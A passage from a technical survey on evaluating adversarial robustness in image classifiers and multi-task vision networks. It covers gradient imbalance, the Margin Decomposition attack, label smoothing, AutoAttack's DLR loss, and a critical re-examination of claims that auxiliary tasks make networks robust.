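At x = 0, a move to the right lowers the true-class logit by 1 per unit and the wrong-class logit, z_max, by 0.5. The margin loss therefore rises by 0.5 per unit, and the attack moves to +2, where the model still classifies the input correctly, while the adversarial examples are near −2. An attack that raised only z_max would have gone left from the start and found them.

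An image has thousands of pixels, and the two terms may conflict at some and agree at others. To summarise this in one number, Ma and colleagues defined the gradient imbalance ratio. They keep only the pixels where the two gradients have opposite signs, and split these according to which gradient is larger. In each group they add up the absolute values of the combined gradient, giving r₁ for the pixels where z_max dominates and r₂ for those where −z_y dominates. Then

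GIR = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

Suppose that at three pixels the gradient of z_max is (2, −1, 0.5) and that of −z_y is (−1, 3, 1). The ratio excludes the third pixel because the two gradients have the same sign there. The combined gradient has size 1 at the first pixel, where z_max dominates, and 2 at the second, where −z_y dominates, so the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two terms dominate equally often, weighted by gradient size.

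Averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the ratio was much higher for some defences than for an ordinary network or one with standard adversarial training. In later tests, 20 steps of PGD on z_max alone fooled networks trained with four variants of adversarial training more often than 20 steps on the full margin loss did. These variants were adversarial interpolation (Adv-Interp), feature scattering (FeaScatter), bilateral adversarial training (Bilateral) and sensible adversarial training (Sense). On the network with standard adversarial training, the full margin loss worked better, as one would expect, since it uses more information.

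The ratio doesn't predict robustness itself. A defence called MART had a higher ratio than Sense but was about 11 points more accurate under the attack that Ma and colleagues designed to deal with the imbalance.

### Margin Decomposition

That attack, Margin Decomposition, runs PGD in two stages. In the first 20 of its 100 steps, it uses only one term of the margin loss, alternating between z_max and −z_y from one restart to the next. In the remaining 80 steps, it uses the full margin loss, starting from where the first stage ended. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and gradually shrinks to zero.

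The attack's loss weights start at 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, and then switch to 1 and 1. In the example above, a restart that begins with z_max would reach −2 in the first stage and stay there in the second.

Adv-Interp classified 90.25% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. With perturbations of up to 8/255, ordinary PGD lowered this accuracy by 17.2 points and Margin Decomposition lowered it by 45.2. Margin Decomposition lowered it by 44.5 points without its second stage and by 43.2 with its stages reversed, so the order of the stages made only a small difference.

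This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the PGD attack took steps of 0.8/255 while Margin Decomposition began with steps of 16/255. A cleaner test used SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and changed only the loss. On 1,000 images, switching to the two-stage loss raised the attack's success rate from 24.8% to 40.3% on Adv-Interp, from 28.2% to 45.6% on FeaScatter, and from 37.9% to 48.8% on Sense.

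More restarts had exposed the logit penalties, but they helped much less here. Ma and colleagues ran 400 steps of PGD from 100 starting points on 1,000 images. Compared with an ordinary PGD test, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points on Adv-Interp, 4.5 on FeaScatter and 3.9 on Sense. It rose by 3.1 on Bilateral, probably because the sample was smaller, since extra restarts cannot raise a model's accuracy on the same images. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, made PGD weaker on three of the four. New starting points and longer runs help little if the gradient points the wrong way across most of the permitted region.

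The four defences also showed none of the five symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. PGD beat FGSM, an attack with an unlimited budget fooled the networks on every image, and neither SPSA nor adversarial examples made on another network did better than PGD. Testing 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images revealed no adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

### Label smoothing as a weighted loss

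Adv-Interp, FeaScatter and Bilateral all train with label smoothing. The usual label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. With K classes and a smoothing factor s, label smoothing instead gives every class s/K and adds a further 1 − s to the true class. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced the technique to stop classifiers from becoming overconfident, and reported a gain of about 0.2 points in ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

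The same paper showed that this is equivalent to a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses:

L = (1 − s) · H(true label, p) + s · H(uniform label, p)

Here p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and H is the cross-entropy between a label and p. The first loss is lowest when the true class has probability 1, and the second when all classes have probability 1/K. The smoothing factor is therefore a loss weight.

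The sum is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the smoothed label. With ten classes and s = 0.5, the true class should have probability 0.55 and each other class 0.05, which requires a gap of ln(0.55/0.05) ≈ 2.4 between their logits. With s = 0.9, the gap should be only about 0.75. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured the logits of trained networks and found ranges of about 2.5 and 0.8, compared with about 20 without smoothing. Label smoothing thus keeps logits small, as logit squeezing does, and also pulls the wrong-class logits towards one value. Ma and colleagues argued that this flattens the gradients of the wrong classes, so that −z_y dominates the attack.

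They tested the idea by training the same architecture with and without smoothing at s = 0.5. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary + label smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial + label smoothing | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

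All of the apparent gain from smoothing at this weight came from the weakness of PGD. Under PGD, smoothing appeared to add 10.9 points to the accuracy of the ordinary network and 5.8 to that of the adversarially trained one. Under Margin Decomposition, it added nothing to the first and took 0.16 points from the second, too small a difference to matter on 10,000 test images.

Larger weights can make a network seem much more robust than it is. Fu and colleagues trained networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and varied only the smoothing factor. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD became substantial once the factor exceeded 0.3 and peaked at 74.8% with a factor of 0.9, compared with 51.2% for a network with standard adversarial training. The 0.9 network's accuracy fell to 6.9% under a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and to 0.15% under an attack that chooses its starting points to make the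 logits more varied. The adversarially trained network kept 49.4% and 49.1% under the same two attacks.

Fu and colleagues doubted that imbalanced gradients were the whole explanation. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss had barely changed the PGD result (74.1%), whereas larger steps and better starting points had broken the defence. The objection is fair, but it doesn't rule out an imbalance, since −z_y is a term in both losses and could dominate both. Margin Decomposition also begins with very large steps, which may account for part of its success. Fu and colleagues' network also showed two of the symptoms that the four defences above lacked. FGSM beat 20-step PGD on it, and adversarial examples made on an ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 8.2%.

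The effect of smoothing also depends on how adversarial examples are generated during training. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained networks on one-step FGSM examples that started from a large random change. Raising the smoothing factor from 0 to 0.75 increased accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 75%. The effect was much smaller when training used ten attack steps instead of one. They also cited earlier work in which moderate smoothing did improve robustness and excessive smoothing reduced it, so the technique may sometimes be useful.

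### AutoAttack and its rescaled margin loss

Croce and Hein took a broader approach to unreliable losses and step sizes. They designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to choose any settings, and so that its four parts would fail in different situations:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on a rescaled margin loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that moves an image into another class, again for nine wrong classes.
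- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries to the model per image.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at preset iterations. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

The second loss exists because cross-entropy can fail on confident models. Its gradient with respect to the input is

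(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i.

When p_y is almost 1, every coefficient is almost 0, and a computer may round the whole gradient to exactly 0. This happened with one CIFAR-10 model, on which Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.3% on unaltered images to 79.7%. With the rescaled loss, accuracy fell to 41.2%. Dividing the model's logits by a constant, which doesn't change its predicted classes, also made PGD far more effective.

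The rescaled loss is called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Its untargeted version divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = −(z_y − z_max) / (z₁ − z₃)

The subscripts 1 and 3 mark the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the next two classes have 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten gives −20/40, which is the same loss, and adding a constant to each logit doesn't change it either.

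The denominator has another effect, which may help to explain why the loss works well on smoothed networks. For a correctly classified image, the true class has the highest logit, so z₁ = z_y and z_max = z₂. The gradient of the DLR loss is then proportional to

(z_y − z₃)∇z₂ − (z₂ − z₃)∇z_y − (z_y − z₂)∇z₃

The plain margin loss gives ∇z₂ and −∇z_y a weight of 1 each, but in DLR their weights depend on the logits. Label smoothing makes the wrong-class logits nearly equal, so z₂ − z₃ is small and the true-class term almost disappears. With logits of 2.2, −0.2 and −0.3, the weights are 2.5 on ∇z₂ and 0.1 on −∇z_y. DLR therefore reduces the influence of the term that Ma and colleagues blamed for misleading PGD.

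The results for Adv-Interp fit this explanation. Under Auto-PGD, the model's accuracy was 71.4% with cross-entropy, 49.4% with the untargeted DLR loss and 37.5% with the targeted version. Large early steps were therefore not enough on this model, although they were enough on the purely smoothed network of Fu and colleagues. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, reduced accuracy to 66.9%, lower than Auto-PGD did with cross-entropy.

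A 2020 defence had a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. AutoAttack, which counts the worst result for each image across four attacks, reduced this to 18.5%. Each attack alone left accuracy higher: 40.0% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 32.3% under Auto-PGD with DLR, 79.3% under FAB and 20.4% under Square Attack. FAB did not lower accuracy at all, since the model also scored 79.3% without any attack.

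Croce and Hein ran the set of four attacks on 49 published models without random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13. The worst result for each image across the four attacks is still a standard measure, and Torp and colleagues used it for their face-recognition networks in 2026.

### A changed ranking of 17 defences

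Ma and colleagues made their own ensemble from AutoAttack by replacing Square Attack with Margin Decomposition, and the DLR attack with a version of Margin Decomposition that targets each wrong class in turn. They then compared attacks on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, all with a budget of 8/255. The table shows seven of these models, with their places among the 17 in brackets. Robust WideResNet uses an architecture that its designers chose for robustness.

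| Defence | PGD | Margin Decomposition | AutoAttack | Margin Decomposition ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 73.05% (1st) | 45.07% | 36.46% (15th) | 36.55% |
| FeaScatter | 69.35% (2nd) | 42.16% | 36.65% (13th) | 36.25% |
| Robust WideResNet | 64.98% (3rd) | 62.91% | 62.54% (1st) | 62.54% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% (6th) | 39.39% | 36.61% (14th) | 36.48% |
| Sense | 60.61% (8th) | 39.91% | 34.19% (16th) | 33.84% |
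| TRADES | 54.98% (12th) | 52.74% | 52.54% (6th) | 52.51% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% (16th) | 44.70% | 44.45% (10th) | 44.45% |

Under PGD, Adv-Interp was the best of the 17 defences, nearly 28 points ahead of standard adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it was 8 points behind standard adversarial training and ranked about fifteenth, in a near tie with FeaScatter and Bilateral. Croce and Hein had independently measured its robust accuracy at 36.45%, compared with the 68.7% originally reported.

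Margin Decomposition alone still overestimated Adv-Interp's robustness by almost 9 points. Targeting each wrong class in turn lowered the estimate to 37.54%, nearly the same as with the targeted DLR attack. But targeting alone was not enough, since a multi-target PGD attack on the plain margin loss, with small fixed steps, gave an estimate of 66.30%.

The two ensembles' results differ by less than 0.1 points on 13 of the 17 defences, and by at most 0.4 on the others. Compared with AutoAttack, PGD overestimated the robustness of Adv-Interp, FeaScatter, Bilateral and Sense by 24 to 37 points. It overestimated the other 13 by less than 10 points, and most of them by less than 5. The serious failures were therefore concentrated in a few training methods, although AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of some later defences.

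Label smoothing is a likely cause for three of those four defences, and the controlled test supports this. The fourth, Sense, doesn't use label smoothing. During training, it stops altering an image once the loss reaches a set threshold. Ma and colleagues suspected that this evens out the wrong-class scores much as smoothing does, but they did not test this by removing the threshold. They offered similar explanations for two other defences, on which Margin Decomposition beat the best earlier untargeted attack by 2 to 3 points.

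### Attack weights that change during the search

Margin Decomposition changes the weights of its loss abruptly, after 20 steps. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, made a gradual change instead. Their attack maximises

p_max(x′) − p_y(x′) + λ · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, p is the vector of class probabilities and p_max is the highest probability of a wrong class. The first two terms are a margin loss in probabilities. The last term rewards any change in the model's output, and its weight λ falls steadily to zero during the attack.

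The gradient of the extra term is 2λ Σ (p_k(x′) − p_k(x)) ∇p_k(x′), so each class k is weighted by the change in its probability so far. If the first steps have raised "dog" from 0.05 to 0.25 and "deer" from 0.05 to 0.10, their weights are 0.20 and 0.05, and in the next step the term weights the gradient for "dog" four times as heavily as the gradient for "deer". Sriramanan and colleagues compared this to momentum, and showed that the term also smoothed the loss surface of a network trained on FGSM examples. The term's gradient is zero at the original image, because no probability has changed yet, so the attack begins by randomly moving each pixel up or down by the full budget.

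The extra term's weight has to fall because the term is a poor measure of success, since it would also grow if the model became more certain of the correct answer. By the end, the attacker is again maximising only the margin, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues had advised attackers to leave out extra terms unless they strengthen the attack, and this term strengthened it in the early steps.

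In single runs of 100 steps on ten CIFAR-10 defences, the attack lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 5.4 points more than PGD did. It also beat FAB, the strongest of the earlier attacks in most of these comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.1 points in about a sixth of the time. The ten defences were fairly well-behaved and did not include Adv-Interp, FeaScatter, Bilateral or Sense, so the results do not show whether the attack would expose the worst cases.

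The margin in probabilities was also more effective than the one in logits. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, later gave a possible reason. The ordinary margin loss is the sum of two cross-entropy losses with equal weights, since

−log p_y + log p_max = z_max − z_y

The gradient of p_max − p_y combines the gradients of two losses. One loss lowers the true class's probability, p_y, and is weighted by p_y. The other raises the leading wrong class's probability, p_max, and is weighted by p_max. If the true class starts at 0.8 and the leading wrong class at 0.1, the attack initially gives eight times as much weight to lowering the true class's probability. The weights become equal as the image reaches the boundary between the two classes. Xie and colleagues used p_max − p_y as the loss in the two stages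 of their Margin Decomposition attack. On 29 of the top-ranked models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they found the attack stronger than earlier single attacks.

Sriramanan and colleagues also used the squared-distance term in training, both to make single-step adversarial examples and as a weighted penalty on the model. Their small CIFAR-10 network kept 47.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.7% for the best earlier one-step method in their tests and 44.6% for adversarial training with PGD. Unlike the gains from label smoothing, this gain held under a strong attack, though ordinary accuracy was about 2 points lower than with either of the other methods. Because they changed the training attack and the penalty together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the penalty's weight.

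## The claim that learning more tasks makes a model robust, 2020

Designers often train one network on several tasks for reasons unrelated to attacks, such as saving computation. In 2020, Mao and colleagues argued that extra tasks also make a network harder to fool, and that networks are fragile partly because people train them on too few tasks. They supported this with a theorem about attacks on several tasks at once and with experiments on up to 11 vision tasks. If they were right, adding an auxiliary loss would provide some robustness without the extra computation that adversarial training requires.

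### First-order vulnerability

The theorem uses a formula that Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derived in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. For a small change δ to the input, the loss rises by about ∇ₓL · δ, the dot product of the gradient and the change. The attacker picks the permitted change that makes this product largest, so

ΔL ≈ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |∇ₓL · δ| = ε · ‖∇ₓL‖*

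Here ‖·‖* is the dual norm, the largest dot product that a change of size 1 can have with the gradient. For an L2 budget, it is the gradient's ordinary length, and for an L∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With a gradient of (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.5 under L2 and 0.7 under L∞.

To test the formula, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with several defences at different strengths. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable to PGD, almost regardless of the defence. The attack budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 on the 0–255 scale.

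They also acknowledged the formula's limits. At larger budgets, the curvature of the loss may matter more than its slope. The formula may not apply to networks with masked gradients. A rise in the loss also does not necessarily mean lower accuracy, since rescaling a network's weights can change its cross-entropy without changing any of its decisions.

### The theorem for M tasks

Mao and colleagues applied the formula to the average loss over M tasks, in which every task has a loss weight of 1/M. If r_c is the gradient of task c's loss with respect to the input, the combined gradient is R = (1/M) Σ r_c. Its squared length is

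‖R‖² = (1/M²) · ( Σ ‖r_c‖² + 2 Σ r_i · r_j )

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different tasks. The theorem assumes that every task's gradient averages to zero over the data and has the same variance, σ². The average of each ‖r_c‖² is then σ², and the average of each dot product is the covariance of the two gradients.

The general theorem allows a different covariance for each pair. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, each of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs contributes ρσ², and the result simplifies to

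average of ‖R‖² = σ² · (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M

The vulnerability to a multi-task attack is therefore proportional to √((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M). (Strictly, the square root of an average square is an upper limit on the average length, but the two are close if gradients have similar lengths on different images.)

| Number of tasks, M | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
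| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

For uncorrelated tasks, the factor is 1/√M, so four tasks halve the vulnerability. With a correlation of 0.5, four tasks lower the factor only to √(2.5/4) ≈ 0.79. As the number of tasks grows, the factor approaches √ρ, so at this correlation it never falls below about 0.71. Mao and colleagues concluded that extra tasks help most when they are least related, and that it would be impossible to find an example that fooled an unlimited number of uncorrelated tasks.

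### Damage to the average and damage to one task

The theorem concerns the average loss, but an attacker can target the loss of a single task. Suppose a network has four tasks whose gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the attacker has an L2 budget of ε.

| Attack | Rise in loss 1 | Rise in each other loss | Rise in the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task, equal weights | 0.5ε | 0.5ε | 0.5ε |
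| Single-task, on task 1 | ε | 0 | 0.25ε |

The multi-task attack raises the average loss half as much as an attack on a network with only one such task would, as the theorem predicts. But the single-task attack still raises loss 1 by the full ε. Task 1 is as vulnerable as before unless training on the other tasks makes its gradient smaller.

The result also depends on dividing the total loss by M, the number of tasks. Measured by the total loss, the multi-task attack achieves 2ε on the four-task network, twice what is possible on the one-task network. For uncorrelated tasks, the total damage grows as √M while the average damage shrinks as 1/√M.

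The result is still useful for some systems. An attacker who must harm all four tasks with a single change does half as much harm to each one as a separate attack on it would. Mao and colleagues gave the example of a car that can rely on its depth estimates when an attack has corrupted its object labels.

M is the number of tasks the attacker selects, so the proof does not involve training. One experiment also involved no training. Mao and colleagues took a network already trained to label every pixel of a street scene and treated each output pixel as a separate task. As they selected more pixels, the gradient norm fell and accuracy under FGSM and PGD rose. The network never changed, so this experiment measured how hard it is to attack many targets at once. Testing whether learning an extra task protects the main task requires an attack on the main task.

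### The theorem's assumptions

Mao and colleagues justified the zero-mean assumption by saying that the model has converged. But convergence concerns the gradient of the total loss with respect to the network's parameters, whereas the proof needs each task's gradient with respect to the input to average to zero. This matters little because the same calculation works without the assumption if ρ is defined as the average dot product of two tasks' gradients divided by their average squared length.

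The assumption of equal size matters much more. If an uncorrelated second task has gradients k times as long as those of the main task, the factor for two tasks is √(1 + k²)/2. This is below 1 only if k is less than √3, or about 1.73. With k = 10, adding the task makes the network about five times as vulnerable by this measure.

Large differences in gradient size are common because gradient size depends on choices such as units. An absolute depth error in centimetres has a gradient a hundred times as large as the same error in metres. Mao and colleagues ran into this problem with depth estimation. The combined gradient norm generally fell as they added tasks, but depth was an exception, which they attributed to the unlimited range of depth values. Changing a loss weight has the same effect as changing units, so a designer can raise or lower this measure of vulnerability without changing the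 network.

The theorem also uses the L2 norm, while the experiments used L∞ budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient were almost proportional across their networks, so the result might also hold for L∞ attacks. However, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, confirmed that extra tasks help against L2 attacks but found that they do not reliably help against L∞ attacks.

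Finally, the formula is exact only for vanishingly small changes. The main experiments used an attack budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, about three times the budget at which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the link between gradient norms and PGD.

### Results under multi-task attacks

Mao and colleagues used two datasets, Cityscapes and Taskonomy. They trained networks on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes, for semantic segmentation (labelling each pixel with the type of object it shows), depth estimation and reconstruction of the input image. Taskonomy contains indoor scenes with labels for many tasks, including surface directions, edges and keypoints. They used its smallest version, which has 9,464 images of 1,500 rooms, and kept a fifth of the rooms for testing.

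The segmentation score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. Under a multi-task PGD attack on Cityscapes, mIoU was 15.75% for a segmentation-only network, 16.01% with depth added and 16.36% with reconstruction added as well. The depth error fell from 6.81 for a depth-only network to 6.08 with two tasks and 5.81 with three. On Taskonomy, with equal weights and up to six tasks, segmentation gained up to 7 points of mIoU, and error on other tasks fell by up to 60%.

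As in the earlier two-task example, the extra tasks could have improved these results by diverting the attack, without making segmentation or depth estimation any harder to attack. In the standard setting, the attacks also ran for only 5 steps at a budget of 4. An equally weighted sum is only one way to attack several tasks, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) later asked whether one attack could be designed to hit them all in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*.

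### Results under single-task attacks

Mao and colleagues recognised that single-task attacks needed their own tests, and these tests provide the better evidence for their claim. They gave the main task a weight of 1 and the auxiliary tasks a smaller weight, then attacked only the main task. On Cityscapes, they used the FGSM, PGD, MIM and Houdini attacks. MIM adds momentum to the steps of an iterative attack, and Houdini uses a substitute loss designed to lower a score such as mIoU directly. The table gives segmentation mIoU in percent, with an attack budget of 4 and an auxiliary weight of 0.001.

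| Attack | Segmentation only | + depth | + reconstruction | + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.58 | 48.61 | 49.61 | 48.19 |
| FGSM | 26.35 | 26.28 | 26.79 | 26.71 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 13.04 | 13.64 | 14.76 | 14.48 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.15 | 10.51 | 11.22 | 11.52 |
| MIM, 100 steps | 9.90 | 10.17 | 10.93 | 11.24 |
| Houdini, 100 steps | 5.04 | 5.14 | 6.24 | 6.21 |

Under the 100-step attacks, adding reconstruction, alone or with depth, raised mIoU by 1.0 to 1.4 points, and adding depth alone raised it by 0.1 to 0.4. These gains persisted as the attack grew longer, whereas most of those from the logit penalties disappeared. Between 10 and 100 steps of PGD, the gain from reconstruction shrank from 1.7 points to 1.1 and the gain from depth from 0.6 to 0.4, while the gain from both together stayed at 1.4. When depth was the main task, adding segmentation reduced the error under 100 steps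 of PGD by about 10%, from 10.80 to 9.69.

Small gains like these are hard to interpret without repeated training runs, which Mao and colleagues did not report. Even with no attack, the four networks in the table differ by up to 1.4 points. All four were also easy to fool, losing at least three-quarters of their score under 100 steps of PGD.

The large gap between FGSM and PGD is another reason to be cautious about the theorem, because PGD's extra steps would not have strengthened the attack if the loss were linear within the perturbation budget.

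In the much broader Taskonomy experiment, Mao and colleagues paired each of 11 main tasks with each of the other ten, trained 110 networks and attacked the main task with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 4. They reported better performance under attack for 90 of the 110 pairs, although their table of relative changes has only 88 positive entries. The average relative improvement was 10.23%, including the pairs that got worse. Without an attack, 70 pairs improved, and the average improvement over all 110 was 4.7%.

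The benefit depended on the tasks. The two depth tasks improved by about 23% on average and the other nine by about 7%. The median change across all task pairs was 7.6%. Adding segmentation cut the error of one depth task by 59%, while adding reshading (predicting how the scene looks under a standard light) made the other depth task 17% worse. Every auxiliary task raised segmentation's mIoU, from 13.36% to between 13.78% and 19.32%. Image reconstruction became slightly less robust on average.

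All four kinds of attack use gradients, and the iterative ones took fixed steps of 1 on the 0–255 scale. Mao and colleagues observed that running PGD for more than 50 steps on Taskonomy did not strengthen the attack. This is mildly reassuring, but long runs of PGD had also failed to reveal the weakness of Adv-Interp, whose apparent robustness vanished under a better attack loss. A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack would have helped check for gradient masking.

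### The choice of auxiliary weights

The auxiliary weight ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, depending on the tasks. On Cityscapes, it was 0.001 whenever segmentation was the main task. When depth was the main task, it was 0.1 with one auxiliary task and 0.01 with two. Mao and colleagues gave no procedure for choosing these values.

For Taskonomy, Mao and colleagues reported in their supplement that they tried weights of 0.1 and 0.01 for each pair and kept the one that gave higher robust accuracy. They described a training set and a test set but no validation set, so they probably chose the weights on the same images they used for the final results.

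This procedure favours the multi-task networks, because it compares the better of two runs with a single baseline run. If the auxiliary task made no difference and runs varied only by chance, the better of two would still beat the baseline two times out of three, giving about 73 apparent improvements in 110 pairs. The actual count was higher, and some of the gains were large, so the choice of weights is unlikely to explain all of them. But ten pairs share each baseline, so one baseline run that scored low by chance could make all ten auxiliary tasks look helpful, which is the pattern seen for four of the 11 main tasks.

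The supplement says that choosing the weights is important because tasks interact in complex ways, but it doesn't report results for the rejected weights. About half the pairs ended up with each value. This could mean that different pairs need different weights, or that luck largely determined which run did better. Readers can't tell from the published figures how many of the 110 pairs would have improved with a single fixed weight.

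The small weights in these experiments also differ from the theorem's assumption that every task has the same weight. For two uncorrelated tasks with gradients of equal length and weights that add up to 1, the theorem's factor becomes √(w₁² + w₂²). Equal weights give 0.71, a ratio of 1 to 0.1 gives 0.91, and a ratio of 1 to 0.001 gives 0.999. Cancellation between gradients therefore can't account for the Cityscapes segmentation gains, and a single-task attack avoids this cancellation anyway. If those gains are real, they must come from changes in the shared layers during training.

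### Extra tasks during adversarial training

Auxiliary tasks appeared to help more when Mao and colleagues combined them with adversarial training. On Cityscapes, an adversarially trained segmentation network scored 19.63% under 100 steps of PGD. Adding depth with a weight of 0.01 raised this to 21.96%, and the score under Houdini from 17.05% to 19.45%. With depth as the main task, adding segmentation lowered the error under attack by 8.4%. The networks also did better on unaltered images. Adversarial training alone had a much larger effect, raising the score under PGD by about 9.5 points.

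The multi-task networks received more training, however. For each batch of images, the algorithm first attacked the main task alone and updated the network, then attacked the weighted sum of all the tasks' losses and updated it again. The single-task network got only the first attack and update, and both kinds trained for 200 passes through the data. Mao and colleagues suggested that the more varied adversarial examples helped. A fairer baseline would have had two single-task attacks and updates per batch, to separate the benefit of the extra task from the benefit of the extra updates.

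### Related evidence

A few months earlier, Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020), in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, had reached a similar conclusion with very different weights. They trained one network on Cityscapes segmentation and on depth estimation from unlabelled driving videos in another dataset, KITTI. In the shared layers, they combined the two gradients as

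g = (1 − λ) · g_depth + λ · g_segmentation

In the main experiments λ was 0.1, so the auxiliary task had nine times the weight of the main task. Under FGSM on the segmentation loss with a budget of 4, the network trained on both tasks kept 52.2% of its clean mIoU, compared with 29.6% for a network trained only on segmentation. It also did better under PGD.

Klingner and colleagues tested how the result depended on the loss weight λ, comparing values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under FGSM. The gain on Cityscapes was largely the same for all three, but on KITTI only a good choice of λ brought a significant gain. They reported the same pattern for their other attacks and types of noise but published the curves only for FGSM, an attack that can greatly overstate robustness. Their multi-task network was also trained on nearly 29,000 additional images. Even with λ = 1, when the depth task sent no gradient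 into the shared layers, the network outperformed the baseline on unaltered images, because the extra images still affected its normalisation statistics. They concluded that at least part of the benefit of multi-task training came from the additional data.

Later theory supports a narrower claim. In *Adversarially Robust Multi-Task Representation Learning*, Watkins studied networks that learn a shared representation from several tasks and then use it for a new task with little data. The error bounds show that adversarial training on diverse tasks can help protect the model against attacks on the new task. This differs from adding an auxiliary loss to ordinary training, because the source tasks already include adversarial examples.

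In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) still credit Mao and colleagues with showing that multi-task learning increases robustness because attacking several tasks is harder. But in their own experiment with separate networks for object detection and segmentation, a joint attack reduced the detection score from 29.8 to 0.12 and the segmentation score from 19.8 to 0.37, on a scale of 0 to 100. Attacks on one network at a time reduced these scores to 0.04 and 0.01, so having to fool both made almost no practical difference.

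## The re-test that traced the gain to task weights and weak attacks, 2021–2022

Mao and colleagues had tested auxiliary tasks with small perturbation budgets and with loss weights that varied from pair to pair. Ghamizi and colleagues changed these conditions to see how far the claim held. They found that extra tasks gave no reliable protection against L∞ attacks with larger budgets. Adjusting the loss weights seemed to help a lot under PGD, but most of that gain disappeared under two stronger attacks.

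### The networks and the measure of damage

The experiments covered 11 tasks from Taskonomy, which Mao and colleagues had also used. Five of the tasks supply most of the published figures:

- segmentation
- z-depth, the distance to a surface along the camera's viewing direction
- Euclidean depth, the straight-line distance from the camera
- surface normals, the direction each surface faces
- edge detection, which here means finding the edges where one object hides another

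Each network had a separate decoder for each task and a shared encoder, ResNet18, which is a standard 18-layer image network. The losses had equal weights except in experiments on the weights themselves. The usual attack was 25 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, twice the budget in Mao and colleagues' main tests.

The paper reports 935 multi-task models. Ghamizi's doctoral thesis, *Multi-objective Robust Machine Learning For Critical Systems With Scarce Data* (2022), which includes the paper's appendix, lists settings that add up to only 488. The largest settings have 121 models each (11 × 11), covering each of 11 tasks alone and paired with each of the other ten. Most of the evidence is therefore about pairs of tasks.

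Accuracy under attack has no obvious meaning for a task such as depth estimation, so Ghamizi and colleagues defined the relative task vulnerability:

v = average over images of (error after attack − error before) / (error before)

The error is 1 − mIoU for segmentation and the mean squared error for the other tasks. If an attack raises the error on an image from 0.2 to 1.0, that image contributes 4 to the average. A lower v is supposed to mean a more robust network.

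### Norms, budgets and architectures

Extra tasks helped against L2 attacks but not reliably against L∞ attacks, whether those attacks targeted the main task or all tasks together.

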